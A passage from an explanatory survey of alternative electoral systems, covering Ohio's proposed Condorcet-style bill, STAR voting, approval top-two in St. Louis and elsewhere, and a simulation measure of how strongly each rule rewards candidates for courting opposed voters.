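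The bill leaves the presidency alone but covers Congress, the governorship and most other offices. Wendel (2026), in *S.B. 395 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's official summary, works through an election with five million voters. Candidates A and C belong to the same party, and C is the favourite of only 20,000 people. Under plurality those 20,000 votes would cost A the election, and B would win by 10,000. In the pairwise count A beats B by 10,000 and C by almost five million. (IRV would elect A as well, since C would drop out and C's votes would pass to A.)

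A second example has a cycle. A beats B by 10,000 votes, B beats C by 2,000 and C beats A by 100,000. C wins because its defeat is the smallest.

Blessing describes a primary in which voters choose up to three candidates, rather than one as in Foley and Maskin's. That would help someone like Portman, who could pick up votes from people whose favourite was Vance or Ryan. It would also give candidates a reason to seek votes beyond their base. Blessing expects them to pay more attention to independents, whom he puts at over 70 percent of Ohio's registered voters.

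Small parties have more to lose under the bill. Every recognised party can currently put a candidate on the November ballot, but a party whose candidates all finished fourth or lower in the primary would have none. The pairwise ballot also has no room for write-in candidates. In *Implement top-three primary, consensus general election system*, the Libertarian Party of Ohio objects that the bill narrows the route to the general election. Independents would find it easier to enter the primary, though, since a statewide candidate would need 1,000 signatures instead of 5,000.

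The Ohio General Assembly's *Sub. S. B. No. 395*, a draft substitute bill, would limit the system to Congress and certain state offices, including governor and the state legislature. The bill had not left its Senate committee by late October 2026, according to the legislature's page on it.

### A winner with few first choices

If Portman had won, five voters in six would have preferred someone else, and he would have beaten a candidate with nearly three times as many first choices. Critics doubt that such a winner has a real mandate, or enough committed supporters to govern effectively.

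The usual reply is that first choices depend on who else is running, and this applies to Portman as it did to Purple. Wendel's first example, though written for another purpose, is an extreme case. C is the first choice of 0.4 percent of voters but beats B by 10,000 votes. If A withdrew, C would become the first choice of just over half the electorate, even though nobody's opinion of C had changed.

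Foley and Maskin think Americans fixate on first choices because they are used to plurality voting, and they chose the pairwise ballot partly to break that habit. Newspapers could not print the 16 percent because there would be no first choices to report. That might make the result easier to accept, but whether a winner should have more enthusiastic support is a separate question.

The objection is stronger when voters know little about the compromise candidate. Two hostile camps may each prefer a little-known candidate to the other side's, which gives that candidate a reason to stay vague, since any clear position might offend one of the camps. Competition should limit this. Red can tell Blue's supporters what is wrong with Purple, and a second, better-known moderate can enter without splitting the vote in the middle, because the two moderates' supporters can still rank both of them above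 Red and Blue. The top-three primary also helps, but not much in a small field, where a candidate might come third with a few percent of the vote.

In *A Top-3 Presidential Election System*, Foley applied the plan to the 2024 race and judged that Nikki Haley would almost certainly have beaten both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Haley was already well known to voters, but polls about hypothetical contests cannot measure how well a compromise candidate would do after months of attacks from both sides.

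### A complicated count and a short record

Opponents also say that Condorcet voting is too complicated. With ten candidates there are 45 contests to count, and a long table is harder to follow than a list of totals. Limiting the final to three candidates largely solves this. Results for all three contests could appear on election night as the votes came in, whereas an IRV count may have to wait for enough ballots to determine who is eliminated first. Blessing points out that millions of Americans fill in brackets for the college basketball tournament, which has 68 teams. The comparison is loose, since that tournament is a knockout and his election is a round robin, but choosing between two names is a familiar task.

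The pairwise ballot has its own drawbacks. A voter can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a ranked ballot prevents. Voters can also skip a pair, perhaps because they dislike both candidates, which can leave them with no say in the contest that decides the election. A cycle would be the hardest result to explain. In Wendel's second example, officials would have to tell B's supporters that C had won the seat despite losing to B.

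The last objection is that hardly any public elections have used these methods. Foley and Maskin attribute this partly to the work of comparing every pair of candidates, which was impractical on a large scale before modern computers. That can explain the lack of use in the nineteenth century better than in the last few decades, and a three-candidate race needs only three tallies.

The lack of a record matters more for claims about campaigns than for claims about winners. Researchers can use ballots from an IRV election to work out who would have won under a Condorcet method, as they did for Alaska, but those ballots come from a campaign in which Palin had little reason to seek second choices from Peltola's supporters. The ballots also omit people like Portman, who didn't run because they expected to lose. Foley and Maskin themselves list as an open question whether voters' preferences would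 still fall along a left-right spectrum if a state adopted Condorcet voting.

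## STAR voting: scores choose two finalists, preferences choose the winner

A ranked ballot shows that a voter prefers Purple to Red, but not by how much. STAR voting, short for Score Then Automatic Runoff, lets voters show how strong their preferences are by giving each candidate 0 to 5 stars. The STAR Voting campaign tells voters to give their favourite five stars and their last choice none, and to score the others as they wish. Voters may give several candidates the same score, and a blank counts as zero.

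Officials first add up each candidate's stars, and the two candidates with the highest totals become the finalists. Each ballot then counts as one vote for the finalist with the higher score on it, and the finalist with more votes wins. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter at this stage, so a ballot with 1 star against 0 counts as much as one with 5 against 0. A ballot with equal scores for the finalists counts as "no preference" and helps neither, though its stars may have helped decide who the finalists were.

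Suppose the 100 voters in the running example give these scores:

| Voters | Red | Purple | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 Red supporters | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 25 Purple supporters | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 Blue supporters | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total stars** | **275** | **305** | **150** |

Purple and Red are the finalists. Blue's supporters all scored Purple above Red, so Purple wins the runoff by 55 to 45.

Score voting, an older rule, elects the candidate with the highest total, and it can produce a different winner from STAR. Suppose Blue's supporters gave Purple one star each instead of three. Purple's total would fall to 245, and score voting would elect Red with 275. Under STAR, Purple would still win the runoff by 55 to 45, because each of those 30 ballots would count as a full vote for Purple. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight strong feelings should get, since the runoff, like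 a Condorcet method, ignores them. The campaign also argues that the runoff gives voters a reason to score honestly. A voter who gives five stars to every tolerable candidate has no say in a runoff between two of them.

### How many stars a middle candidate needs

Now suppose Red's and Blue's supporters give Purple nothing. Purple has only the 125 stars from Purple's own supporters, fewer than Blue's 150. Red and Blue become the finalists, and Red wins by 70 to 30. IRV produces the same centre squeeze and the same winner.

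Purple reaches the runoff if the other 75 voters give Purple more than 25 stars in total, or about one star from every third voter. To win the runoff, Purple also needs the stars to come from enough different Blue supporters. If nine Blue supporters gave Purple three stars each, Purple would reach the runoff with 152 stars but lose to Red by 45 to 34, because the other 21 would have no preference between the two. If 26 Blue supporters gave Purple one star each, Purple would have 151 stars and beat Red by 51 to 45.

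Purple needs so little help because Purple's base is almost as large as Blue's, and a candidate with a smaller base needs more. Suppose all voters give their favourite five stars, and the weaker of the middle candidate's two rivals gets stars only from supporters. If a share *r* of voters like this rival best and a share *c* like the middle candidate best, the middle candidate reaches the runoff when voters outside the middle candidate's base give that candidate an average of more than 5(*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) stars. The table shows this threshold for Purple and two candidates from earlier sections.

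| Middle candidate | Middle candidate's first choices | Weaker rival's first choices | Average stars needed from other voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 25% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Rob Portman in Ohio, on Foley and Maskin's guess | 16% | 38% | 1.31 |
| Everyone's second choice, between two large camps | 2% | 49% | 2.40 |

IRV would eliminate all three, and a Condorcet method would elect any of them who won both head-to-head contests. Under STAR, the result would depend on how many stars they got from voters who preferred someone else. If every such voter gave Portman one star, he would have 164 stars per 100 voters against at least 190 for the Democrat, Tim Ryan, and would miss the runoff. If they each gave him two, he would have 248, which would probably be enough. STAR therefore partly answers the complaint that Condorcet methods can elect people whom hardly anyone likes much. But it protects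 centrist candidates only if voters use the middle of the scale, and voters in two hostile camps may not do so.

A 2019 trial gives a little evidence about how people use the scale. At a meeting of the Democratic Party in Multnomah County, Oregon, members filled in plurality, IRV and STAR ballots for the party's presidential candidates. Ash, Davis and colleagues, in *Alternative Voting Methods Report*, found that all three rules put Elizabeth Warren first, Bernie Sanders second and Kamala Harris third. The results differed lower down, where Joe Biden and Jay Inslee each had 4 percent of the plurality vote but Inslee received 217 stars and Biden 109. These voters did use the scores to separate candidates who were not their favourites. However, they were activists judging their own party's politicians with nothing at stake, and most supporters of Warren and Sanders liked both, so Blue's supporters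 might be much less generous to Purple.

### What an extra star is worth

In the first stage, each star adds one point to a candidate's total, whoever gives it. The STAR Voting campaign concludes that, in a close race, raising one voter's score from 0 to 2 may help a candidate as much as raising another's from 3 to 5. This is part of its case that politicians would listen to all their constituents. Under plurality, neither change would help unless the candidate became that voter's favourite.

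Candidates can't gain stars from voters who already give them five, so pleasing those voters further helps only by getting more of them to vote. The reward for becoming less objectionable to opponents depends partly on who else is on the ballot, because voters who follow the instructions give their last choice zero, even if they only mildly dislike that candidate. Blue's supporters like Red least, so they would still give a slightly milder Red zero. Red would first have to become as acceptable to them as Purple. If someone more extreme than Red were also running, that candidate would get the zero instead, and Blue's supporters could give a milder Red a star or two.

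Extra stars also matter only if they could change who the finalists are. In the first example, Red is 125 stars ahead of Blue and sure of a place in the runoff, but needs more votes against Purple. Red can gain these even from voters who dislike both finalists, as long as they prefer Red to Purple. The campaign illustrates this with a progressive voter in the Deep South who gives one star to a family-values conservative and none to a white supremacist. If those two become the finalists, the conservative gets that voter's full vote.

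Red would win if six of Blue's supporters moved Red above Purple, the same number as under a Condorcet method. Red would also win if 11 of them scored Red and Purple equally, because Purple's vote would fall to 44. Red might manage that by softening, or by persuading them that Purple is just as bad, so candidates who have a reason to campaign among opposed voters don't always have a reason to be nicer to them.

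A candidate who may not reach the runoff needs a higher total score. If a Red supporter raises Purple from two stars to four, Purple gains two stars but no vote against Red. If a Blue supporter raises Purple from zero to one, Purple gains one star and a vote against Red. Which change helps Purple more depends on whether Purple is more likely to finish third or to lose the runoff.

### Origins and the equality criterion

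Mark Frohnmayer, an Oregon campaigner for electoral reform, proposed STAR in 2014, after a conference that year at which advocates of ranked ballots and advocates of scores or approvals had each dismissed the other side's proposals as unworkable. STAR combines elements of both. Eugene Weekly's *Death STAR* (2020) calls Clay Shentrup a co-inventor. Frohnmayer founded the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR and also supports approval voting and Condorcet methods.

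People close to that campaign wrote the fullest academic case for the rule, *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023). They declare that Sara Wolk is the coalition's executive director, Jameson Quinn has served on its board, and Marcus Ogren, who also wrote the study of candidate incentives discussed earlier, has been a member. They write that they tried to avoid a model biased towards STAR, and that Quinn's early simulations came before any serious campaign for it. Quinn had hoped those simulations would favour a different family of rules.

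STAR's proponents object mainly that IRV uses some voters' lower choices and ignores others', whereas STAR counts every score. Counting STAR ballots also takes only addition, so polling places can publish local results, although for the runoff they must either tally every pair of candidates or wait to learn who the finalists are. The scale runs from 0 to 5 because early simulations found that six levels chose better winners than fewer levels, while more levels added little.

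The published simulations use 10,000 invented electorates with six candidates each. In them, STAR and a version of minimax give the highest voter satisfaction of the rules tested, and voters gain little by exaggerating their scores.

Wolk and colleagues also propose a test they call the equality criterion. Every possible ballot *b* must have a ballot *b′* with the opposite preferences, such that adding both to any election leaves the result unchanged. Formally, *R*(*E*, *b*, *b′*) = *R*(*E*), where *R*(*E*) is the result of election *E*.

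Every STAR ballot has an opposite that cancels its effect. Subtracting each score from five gives the opposite ballot, so 5, 2, 0 becomes 0, 3, 5. Together the two ballots add five stars to every candidate's total, which leaves the same two finalists. In the runoff, the two ballots either cancel out or both express no preference. Condorcet methods such as minimax also have this property, because a reversed ranking cancels the original in every head-to-head contest. Under approval voting, the opposite ballot approves every candidate the original did not.

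Plurality fails when there are more than two candidates, because the opposite of a vote for Red would have to help Purple and Blue equally, and no plurality ballot can do that. IRV fails too. In the version of the example in which three of Blue's supporters put Purple first, Purple led Blue by 28 to 27 and went on to win. Suppose two more voters rank Red, Purple, Blue and another two rank Blue, Purple, Red. These rankings are exact opposites, but Blue now leads Purple by 29 to 28, so Purple is eliminated and Red wins.

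The criterion means that an opponent can hurt a candidate as much as a supporter can help. This gives candidates a reason, absent under plurality voting, to avoid making enemies.

Wolk and colleagues argue that the criterion also deals with vote-splitting. If a party has 51 percent of voters and several candidates, and its opponents have 49 percent and one candidate, the majority can always ensure that one of its candidates wins by giving them all full support. But its voters may not do this. If 26 of the 51 give stars only to one candidate and the other 25 only to another, the opponents' candidate wins the runoff by 49 to 26.

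They also connect the criterion with "one person, one vote", citing the U.S. Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *Wesberry v. Sanders*. That case was about congressional districts with unequal populations, so applying it to ballot-counting rules is an argument by analogy.

### Properties that STAR lacks

STAR is not a Condorcet method, because a Condorcet winner can finish third on stars. Portman would do so if every other voter gave him a single star. Even a majority's favourite can miss the runoff. Suppose 51 voters give A five stars and B and C four each, and the other 49 give B and C five stars each and A none. A would beat either rival head-to-head by 51 to 49, but has 255 stars to their 449 each. B and C take both places in the runoff, which a party might try to arrange by running two similar candidates. The runoff ensures only that more voters prefer the winner to the other finalist than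 the reverse, although the campaign advertises that STAR elects majority-preferred winners "whenever possible".

STAR also lacks IRV's guarantee of later-no-harm. Suppose the only stars Purple gets from outside its base are one each from 24 of Blue's supporters. Purple has 149 stars, one fewer than Blue, so Red faces Blue in the runoff and wins. But if one Red supporter gives Purple two stars, Purple overtakes Blue and beats Red in the runoff by 49 to 45. Red's campaign therefore has some reason to ask its supporters to give Purple no stars. This would not work in the original example, because Purple would still have 215 stars, 90 of them from Blue's supporters.

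The favourite betrayal criterion requires that voters never have to give their favourite less than full support to get a better result. STAR fails this criterion in the strict sense as well. Suppose one Blue supporter has yet to vote, Blue leads Purple by two stars for second place, and Red would beat Blue in a runoff but lose to Purple. If the voter gives both five stars, Blue stays two ahead and reaches the runoff, where Red wins. The voter can stop Red only by giving Blue fewer stars than Purple.

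Wolk and colleagues accept that STAR fails both criteria. They point out that no deterministic rule yet proposed meets both with more than two candidates, and they would rather come close on both than satisfy one and fail the other badly. IRV meets later-no-harm, but in the running example three of Blue's supporters have to rank Purple above Blue to stop Red. Under STAR they could normally help Purple and still give Blue five stars. Wolk and colleagues' position is reasonable, but it replaces a guarantee with an estimate of how often failures occur.

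### Party elections and local ballot measures

Most of STAR's track record comes from Oregon. After the trial in 2019, Multnomah County's Democrats adopted it for internal elections, Deschutes County's Democrats adopted it for endorsements, and the state Democratic Party used it to choose delegates to the 2020 national convention. The Independent Party of Oregon used it for a statewide primary in 2020. Ash and colleagues recommended it for government elections too, but listed the shortage of real-world results as its one drawback. They wrote for a caucus of the state Democratic Party in which Wolk held a post.

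In November 2018 Lane County, which includes the city of Eugene, rejected STAR for county offices by 52.4 percent to 47.6, according to Ballotpedia's *Eugene, Oregon, to vote on STAR voting initiative at May primary election*. Wolk says the measure won a majority within Eugene itself. In 2020 supporters submitted 10,406 signatures for a city measure, but officials who checked a sample ruled the petition 111 valid signatures short. STAR Voting disputes that ruling. The city council split evenly on whether to put the measure on the ballot anyway, and the mayor voted against it.

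Eugene finally voted in May 2024 on a measure to elect the mayor, the city council and the board of the local utility by STAR. It lost, with 15,871 votes in favour (36 percent) and 28,818 against, according to Ballotpedia's *Lane County, Oregon ballot measures*. Wilk (2024), in *Eugene voters reject STAR Voting proposal*, reported that several voter advocacy groups had come out against it in April. They argued that the rule was too little tested and could lead to strategic voting and confusion. Wolk, a chief petitioner for the measure, said people had mischaracterised and misunderstood it. Whole Community News reported that the campaign for STAR raised about $53,700 and a committee opposing it $35,300, so lack of money does not explain the result.

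A statewide petition had already stalled that February, when organisers ran short of money after collecting 33,683 signatures. In November 2024 the small city of Oakridge rejected a three-election trial by only 99 votes.

In December 2025 the city council of Astoria, Oregon, used STAR to choose among five applicants for a vacant seat. KMUN's *Astoria City Council appoints Conklin to Ward 4* reports that Joshua Conklin and Mike Brosius tied for the highest score, that most of the councillors preferred Conklin, and that the council then appointed him in a unanimous formal vote. STAR Voting's *Case Studies* calls this the first use of the rule to elect a municipal official. Only the mayor and councillors voted, so the applicants had no need to campaign among the public.

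Lane County had no STAR measure on its May 2026 ballot. By November 2026, the STAR campaign's website listed a referendum in British Columbia and charter reform in Los Angeles among its current efforts.

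## Approval top-two: a low bar for support, then a majority choice

Approval top-two has the same two stages as STAR, but voters approve as many candidates as they like instead of scoring them. The two most approved candidates then go to a runoff.

Approval voting without a runoff is older than the top-two version. In *Approval Voting*, the economist Robert Weber recalls proposing it as a graduate student after two elections in which similar candidates had split the vote. In one, the 1970 U.S. Senate race in New York, a Conservative won with 39 percent because two rivals had divided the liberal vote. In 2011, Mark Frohnmayer, who later proposed STAR, and Jon Frohnmayer drafted a plan to use approval ballots in Oregon's primaries and send the top two candidates to the general election. The campaign failed to collect enough signatures for the 2014 ballot.

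The table applies the rule to the running example of 100 voters.

| Approvals | Red | Purple | Blue | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters approve only their favourite | 45 | 25 | 30 | Red beats Blue, 70 to 30 |
| Ten Blue supporters also approve Purple | 45 | 35 | 30 | Purple beats Red, 55 to 45 |

If each voter approves only one candidate, the rule works exactly like plurality top-two and Purple misses the runoff. Six more approvals would put Purple in the runoff, and they could come from Red's supporters as easily as from Blue's. The runoff matters too, because approval voting alone would elect Red, who has the most approvals in both rows.

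Purple needs approval from about one in 15 of the voters who prefer someone else. If Foley and Maskin's guess about Ohio is right, Rob Portman would have needed just over a quarter of such voters. A candidate with 2 percent of first choices between two camps of 49 percent would need almost half. Under STAR these candidates need the same fractions of full support, but a voter can't give a fraction of an approval. Weber's rule of thumb for voters who know nothing about the polls is to approve every candidate they rate above their average for the field. Suppose Blue's supporters rate Blue at 5, Purple at 2 and Red at 0. Their average is 2.33, so by this rule they don't approve Purple. Under STAR their two stars each would help Purple reach the runoff, but under approval top-two their mild preference for Purple over Red doesn't count in the first stage.

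### Two elections or one ballot

In real use, voters approve candidates in one election and return weeks later to choose between the two finalists. Ogren's simulations use a single ballot instead, on which voters mark their approvals and rank every candidate. In the runoff, each ballot counts for the finalist it ranks higher. This makes approval top-two easy to compare with other rules, but it assumes that everyone votes in the runoff and that nobody changes their mind between rounds.

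Both assumptions affect whom candidates court. If 11 of Blue's supporters dislike Purple and Red so much that they stay at home, Purple loses the runoff by 45 to 44. Purple therefore has to persuade Blue's supporters to turn out as well as to prefer Purple to Red. Ogren acknowledges that the model leaves out this kind of abstention, which earlier research found in top-two primaries.

The gap between the elections also leaves time for bargaining. *Approval with Runoff* (Delemazure, Lang and colleagues, 2022) notes that eliminated candidates can negotiate over whom to support and that the finalists may adjust their platforms in response. Blue could offer to endorse whichever finalist made the better promise to Blue's community, much as in Horowitz's vote pooling. Neither this paper nor Ogren's analysis includes such bargaining, so the published results may understate how much the two-election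 form rewards cross-cutting appeal. They may also overstate it if many opposed voters stay home.

### What each stage rewards

In the first stage, a candidate gains only when a voter who would not have approved them decides to do so. Red gains nothing if a Blue supporter dislikes Red slightly less but still won't approve Red, or if a Red supporter who already approves Red becomes more enthusiastic. Candidates therefore gain most by courting voters who are undecided about approving them.

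Pleasing firm supporters can still help a candidate a little, because it may make them less willing to approve anyone else. Suppose a Red supporter rates Red at 5, Purple at 3 and Blue at 0. The average is 2.67, so this voter also approves Purple, whose rating is above the average. If Red's campaign raises Red's rating to 7, the average rises to 3.33 and Purple loses the approval.

In the runoff, as in STAR's, candidates gain by getting voters to prefer them to the other finalist. In the table's second row, Red would win the runoff if six of Blue's supporters came to prefer Red to Purple, even if none of them approved of Red.

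The runoff also makes it less risky to approve a second choice. Under approval voting alone, a Blue supporter who approves Purple gives up any say between Purple and Blue. With a runoff, the same voter can still back Blue if those two are the finalists. In simulations by Wolk and colleagues, who include campaigners for STAR, the strongest incentive to vote strategically fell from 10 percent under approval voting to 3 percent with a runoff. (A strategy certain to replace an average candidate with the voter's favourite would score 100 percent.)

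### Why the finalists tend to be alike

Opposed voters matter in a runoff only if they might support either finalist. Red has little hope of winning over Blue's 30 supporters in a runoff against Blue, but can compete for all of them in a runoff against Purple.

Approval ballots make the second kind of runoff more likely, because voters can approve several similar candidates instead of splitting their votes among them. Suppose voters are evenly spread along a scale from 0 to 1 and approve every candidate within 0.3 of their own position. Four candidates stand as follows.

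| Position | First choices | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 30% | 45% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 45% |

Approval top-two sends the two candidates near the middle to the runoff, while plurality top-two sends the two outer ones. The two middle candidates also tie in the runoff. Voters at the far left approve neither of them but prefer the one at 0.45, and either finalist could win by persuading a few voters at the ends of the scale.

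Ogren gives this as the likely reason that adding a runoff increases the value of opposed voters more under approval voting than under plurality. Ogren supports the claim that similar finalists matter with research on the top-two primaries of California and Washington, which appear to produce more moderate winners only when both finalists belong to the same party. Those states use plurality in the first round, so the research doesn't test whether approval ballots produce more runoffs between similar candidates. Whether they do depends on how many voters approve more than one candidate.

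### Candidates who divide a budget

So far candidates have differed in their positions, but they can also compete by promising money, jobs or public works, either to everyone or to a favoured few. The economist Roger Myerson modelled this choice in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (1993). In his model, all voters start out alike. Each candidate chooses a distribution of non-negative offers that averages 1 per voter, and each voter's offer is drawn at random from it. Voters then vote sincerely based on their offers.

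Under plurality, each voter supports the candidate with the best offer. The equilibrium follows from a short argument. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of a candidate's offers that are below *x*. With *K* candidates, an offer of *x* beats the other *K* − 1 offers with probability *F*(*x*)^(*K*−1). This probability must be proportional to *x*. Otherwise offers of some sizes would buy votes more cheaply than others, and candidates would move their money there. Since the average offer is 1, the largest must be *K*, which gives

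*F*(*x*) = (*x*/*K*)^(1/(*K*−1)), for *x* between 0 and *K*.

With two candidates, offers are spread evenly between 0 and 2. With five, each candidate offers half the voters less than 0.32 and a tenth of them more than 3.2. Giertz uses the same model in *Distributive consequences of plurality voting versus proportional representation* and also describes offers as becoming more unequal as competitors are added.

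Approval voting changes the problem because a voter can support several good offers at once. *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) shows the effect in a simpler version of the model, where the winner can either divide the budget among voters, at an average of one euro each, or spend it all on a public good worth *B* euros to everybody.

Suppose there are five candidates, the public good is worth three euros to each voter, and four candidates promise it. The fifth promises slightly more than three euros each to slightly under a third of voters, and nothing to the rest. Under plurality, the fifth candidate wins with about 33 percent of the vote, because the other four split the remaining 67 percent and get about 17 percent each. Under approval voting, the excluded two-thirds can approve all four candidates who promise the public good, so the fifth comes last.

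In general, all the candidates will promise the public good under plurality only if it is worth more than *K* euros per voter, which is five in this case. Under approval voting, it must be worth more than two euros per voter, however many candidates run. Approval voting therefore removes the reward for serving a small minority and ignoring everyone else, but it doesn't require a candidate to serve everyone. If the public good were worth only 1.5 euros per voter, a candidate could win under approval voting by promising slightly more than that to just under two-thirds of voters and nothing to the rest.

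Neither version of the model has a runoff. Adding one would change the plurality result in the five-candidate example, because the fifth candidate would reach the runoff with a third of the vote and then lose by two to one. It would make no difference under approval voting, where that candidate wouldn't reach the runoff. In this example, either a runoff or an approval ballot is enough to force the winner to satisfy a majority.

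In the model, candidates create the minorities through their promises. No voter begins as a loyal supporter or a committed opponent, so the model can't show how much candidates gain by courting people who already dislike them.

### When one faction takes both places

Shared approvals can also help one side take both places in the runoff. In the second row of the first table, Purple reaches the runoff with 35 approvals and beats Red. Suppose Red's party adds a second candidate, Crimson, with almost the same views, and all 45 of Red's supporters approve both. Red and Crimson then reach the runoff with 45 approvals each, although 55 voters prefer Purple to either of them.

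STAR has the same weakness. With the scores used earlier, Purple would still reach the runoff, but if Blue's supporters gave Purple only one star each, Red and Crimson would take both places.

One reply from defenders of these rules is that a minority can't do this to a majority that agrees on an acceptable candidate. If all of Blue's supporters approve Purple as well as Blue, Purple has 55 approvals and leads the first stage. As with STAR, though, the majority has to see the threat and respond to it.

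The plan also requires enough of Red's supporters to approve both candidates. If 11 of the 45 approve Red but not Crimson, Crimson gets 34 approvals and Purple takes second place. Even if the plan works, Red and Crimson then have to compete for the 55 voters who wanted neither. Those voters can elect whichever is slightly more conciliatory, so the party keeps the office but loses some control over who holds it.

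Whether such a runoff is a failure depends partly on the size of the faction. Suppose again that Red is the hardliner and Purple the conciliator of a community with 70 percent of voters. A runoff between them leaves Blue's community without its own candidate, but its members can still choose between the two. FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, objected to Oregon's proposed version in 2013, arguing that voters in one-party districts would often have to choose between two candidates of the same party in November, when turnout is highest. A same-party runoff could be an advantage for anyone who wants candidates to court voters who oppose them.

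A more technical answer is to choose the finalists differently. Delemazure and colleagues study rules that give the first runoff place to the most approved candidate, then reduce the weight of ballots from voters who approved that candidate when filling the second. The strictest version ignores those ballots entirely, so if Red narrowly led Crimson, Crimson's remaining total would be close to zero and Purple would reach the runoff.

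Under this remedy, however, a candidate can lose by winning over opponents. Suppose that, with the original three candidates, four of Blue's supporters also approve Purple. Red has 45 approvals, Blue 30 and Purple 29, so Red faces Blue and wins. Then two other Blue supporters, who had approved only Blue, come to prefer Red to Purple and approve Red as well as Blue. Their ballots no longer count towards second place, so Blue's total falls to 28 and Purple advances with 29. Purple then beats Red by 53 to 47.

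Simply taking the two most approved candidates never has this effect. Delemazure and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable: no rule that chooses two finalists from approvals and then holds a majority vote can both resist duplicate candidates and guarantee that extra support never hurts. (Their proof allows the rule to fail against duplicates when one candidate has everybody's approval.)

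Choosing more varied finalists also loses some of the benefit of having similar ones. In the four-candidate example on the scale, suppose the candidate at 0.45 finishes first. With the strictest discount, second place goes to the candidate at 0.85 instead of the one at 0.55. Voters at the far left would then have an easy choice, so neither finalist would have much reason to court them.

### St. Louis

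St. Louis, Missouri, was the first American city to adopt approval top-two. Its campaigners had wanted ranked-choice voting but switched after learning that the local voting machines couldn't handle it. In November 2020 the measure passed with 68 percent of the vote. It replaced party primaries for mayor and other city offices with a single March primary, followed by a runoff in April.

Tishaura Jones and Cara Spencer reached the runoff in both mayoral elections held since then. The table gives each candidate's approvals as a share of ballots.

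| | March 2021 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tishaura Jones | 57.0% | 33.2% |
| Cara Spencer | 46.4% | 68.2% |
| Third candidate | Lewis Reed, 38.6% | Michael Butler, about 25% |
| Andrew Jones | 14.4% | about 14% |
| Ballots | 44,571 | 34,945 |
| Approvals per ballot | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| April runoff | Tishaura Jones won narrowly | Spencer won, 64.1% to 35.8% |

The leading shares for 2021 match those in St. Louis Magazine's *Tishaura Jones and Cara Spencer are moving on*. For 2025, the ballot and approval totals come from approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), and the runoff result comes from Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*. The 2025 shares of the two lower candidates come from election-night counts that St. Louis Public Radio (2025) reported.

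In 2021 both finalists were Democrats, as was Reed, and Andrew Jones was the only Republican. Under the old system, the Democratic primary would have chosen one Democrat to face him in a heavily Democratic city. The new rule let Republicans help choose between two Democrats, and their votes were worth seeking in a close runoff. The theory predicts this kind of contest, but plurality top-two would often produce it too in a city where one party dominates.

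Most voters in 2025 approved only one candidate. Electorama, a website that analyses ballot data, recounts the primary under plurality rules and lists 11,463 ballots, 33 percent of the total, as "overvotes". These appear to be the ballots with more than one approval. The other 67 percent would have been valid plurality votes.

About three-fifths of Spencer's approvals and of Tishaura Jones's came from voters who approved nobody else. Only 1,359 of Butler's roughly 8,700 approvals did, so more than four in five came from voters who also approved a rival. He finished about 2,900 approvals behind Jones, who took the second place in the runoff. A candidate with a small base could therefore compete for that place by being an acceptable second option, even though two-thirds of voters approved only one candidate.

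Turnout rose from March to April by about 30 percent in 2021 and by more than 40 percent in 2025, so the finalists also had to appeal to people who hadn't voted in March. Before the 2025 runoff, Megan Green, the president of the Board of Aldermen, expected many of Butler's supporters to move to Jones. If they did, it wasn't nearly enough for her to win. Jones's share of the April vote was less than three points above her share of approvals in March.

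St. Louis Magazine's *Spencer topples Jones in St. Louis mayor's race rematch* describes voters angry about basic services, streets that stayed impassable for a week after a January snowstorm, and scandals in the Jones administration. Spencer's victory therefore should not be credited to the voting rule. Vote totals also can't show whether either finalist softened a position or sought out voters who opposed them. That would take evidence about the campaigns, such as where the candidates spent their time and what they promised to whom.

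### Repeal attempts and state bans

City politicians have been less enthusiastic about the rule than voters. In January 2022, some St. Louis aldermen tried to restore partisan primaries. Voters then passed a measure, with 69 percent support, that requires a public vote on any change to the system. Missouri's Amendment 7, which passed in November 2024, bans approval top-two in the state but exempts St. Louis because the city had already adopted it.

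North Dakota went further in April 2025, banning approval voting along with ranked-choice voting. The ban covered Fargo, which had adopted approval voting without a runoff in 2018.

In 2022, Seattle voters chose between approval voting and ranked-choice voting for the city's primaries. Under either system, the top two candidates would advance to a runoff. Fifty-one percent voted to change the existing system, and on a separate question about which system to use, 76 percent chose ranked-choice voting.

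## Measuring how much each group of voters matters to a candidate

Examples such as Red, Purple and Blue can show that a voting rule makes some voters more worth courting than others, but not by how much. It is also easy to choose an example that favors one rule. Ogren notes that one can invent a case in which approval ballots give candidates more balanced incentives than IRV does, and another in which they give less balanced ones. The Candidate Incentive Distribution (CID) instead averages over many random elections to estimate how much a candidate's chance of winning depends on each group of voters, from those who like the candidate least to those who like the candidate most.

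### One small change at a time

The calculation for any voting rule goes as follows:

1. Generate an electorate at random. Each voter has a number for each candidate, called a utility, that says how much the voter likes that candidate.
2. Turn the utilities into ballots, count them and note the winner.
3. Pick one candidate, line up the voters from most opposed to most supportive, and cut the line into equal groups.
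4. Raise one group's utility for that candidate by a small fixed amount, leave everything else alone, and count the new ballots. Do the same with a small reduction.
5. Record whether the candidate went from losing to winning or from winning to losing.
6. Repeat this for every group, every candidate and many thousands of electorates.

Number the groups from 1, the most opposed, to *K*, the most supportive. The raw incentive to please group *k* is then

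*U*(*k*) = P(wins, but would lose if group *k* liked them less)
+ P(loses, but would win if group *k* liked them more)
− P(wins, but would lose if group *k* liked them more)
− P(loses, but would win if group *k* liked them less).

The two terms with minus signs cover cases in which gaining support hurts a candidate, as in the Alaska calculation, where Mary Peltola would have lost if she had gained first choices. Such cases are rare, and under many rules they cannot happen.

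The last step is to divide by the average over all groups:

*CI*(*k*) = *K* × *U*(*k*) / (*U*(1) + *U*(2) + … + *U*(*K*)).

The average value is now always 1. A value of 2 means that candidates gain twice as much by pleasing a voter in that group as by pleasing the average voter. A value of 1/10 means that they gain only as much by pleasing ten voters in the group as by pleasing one average voter. The CID is the graph of these values, with the most opposed voters on the left and the most supportive on the right.

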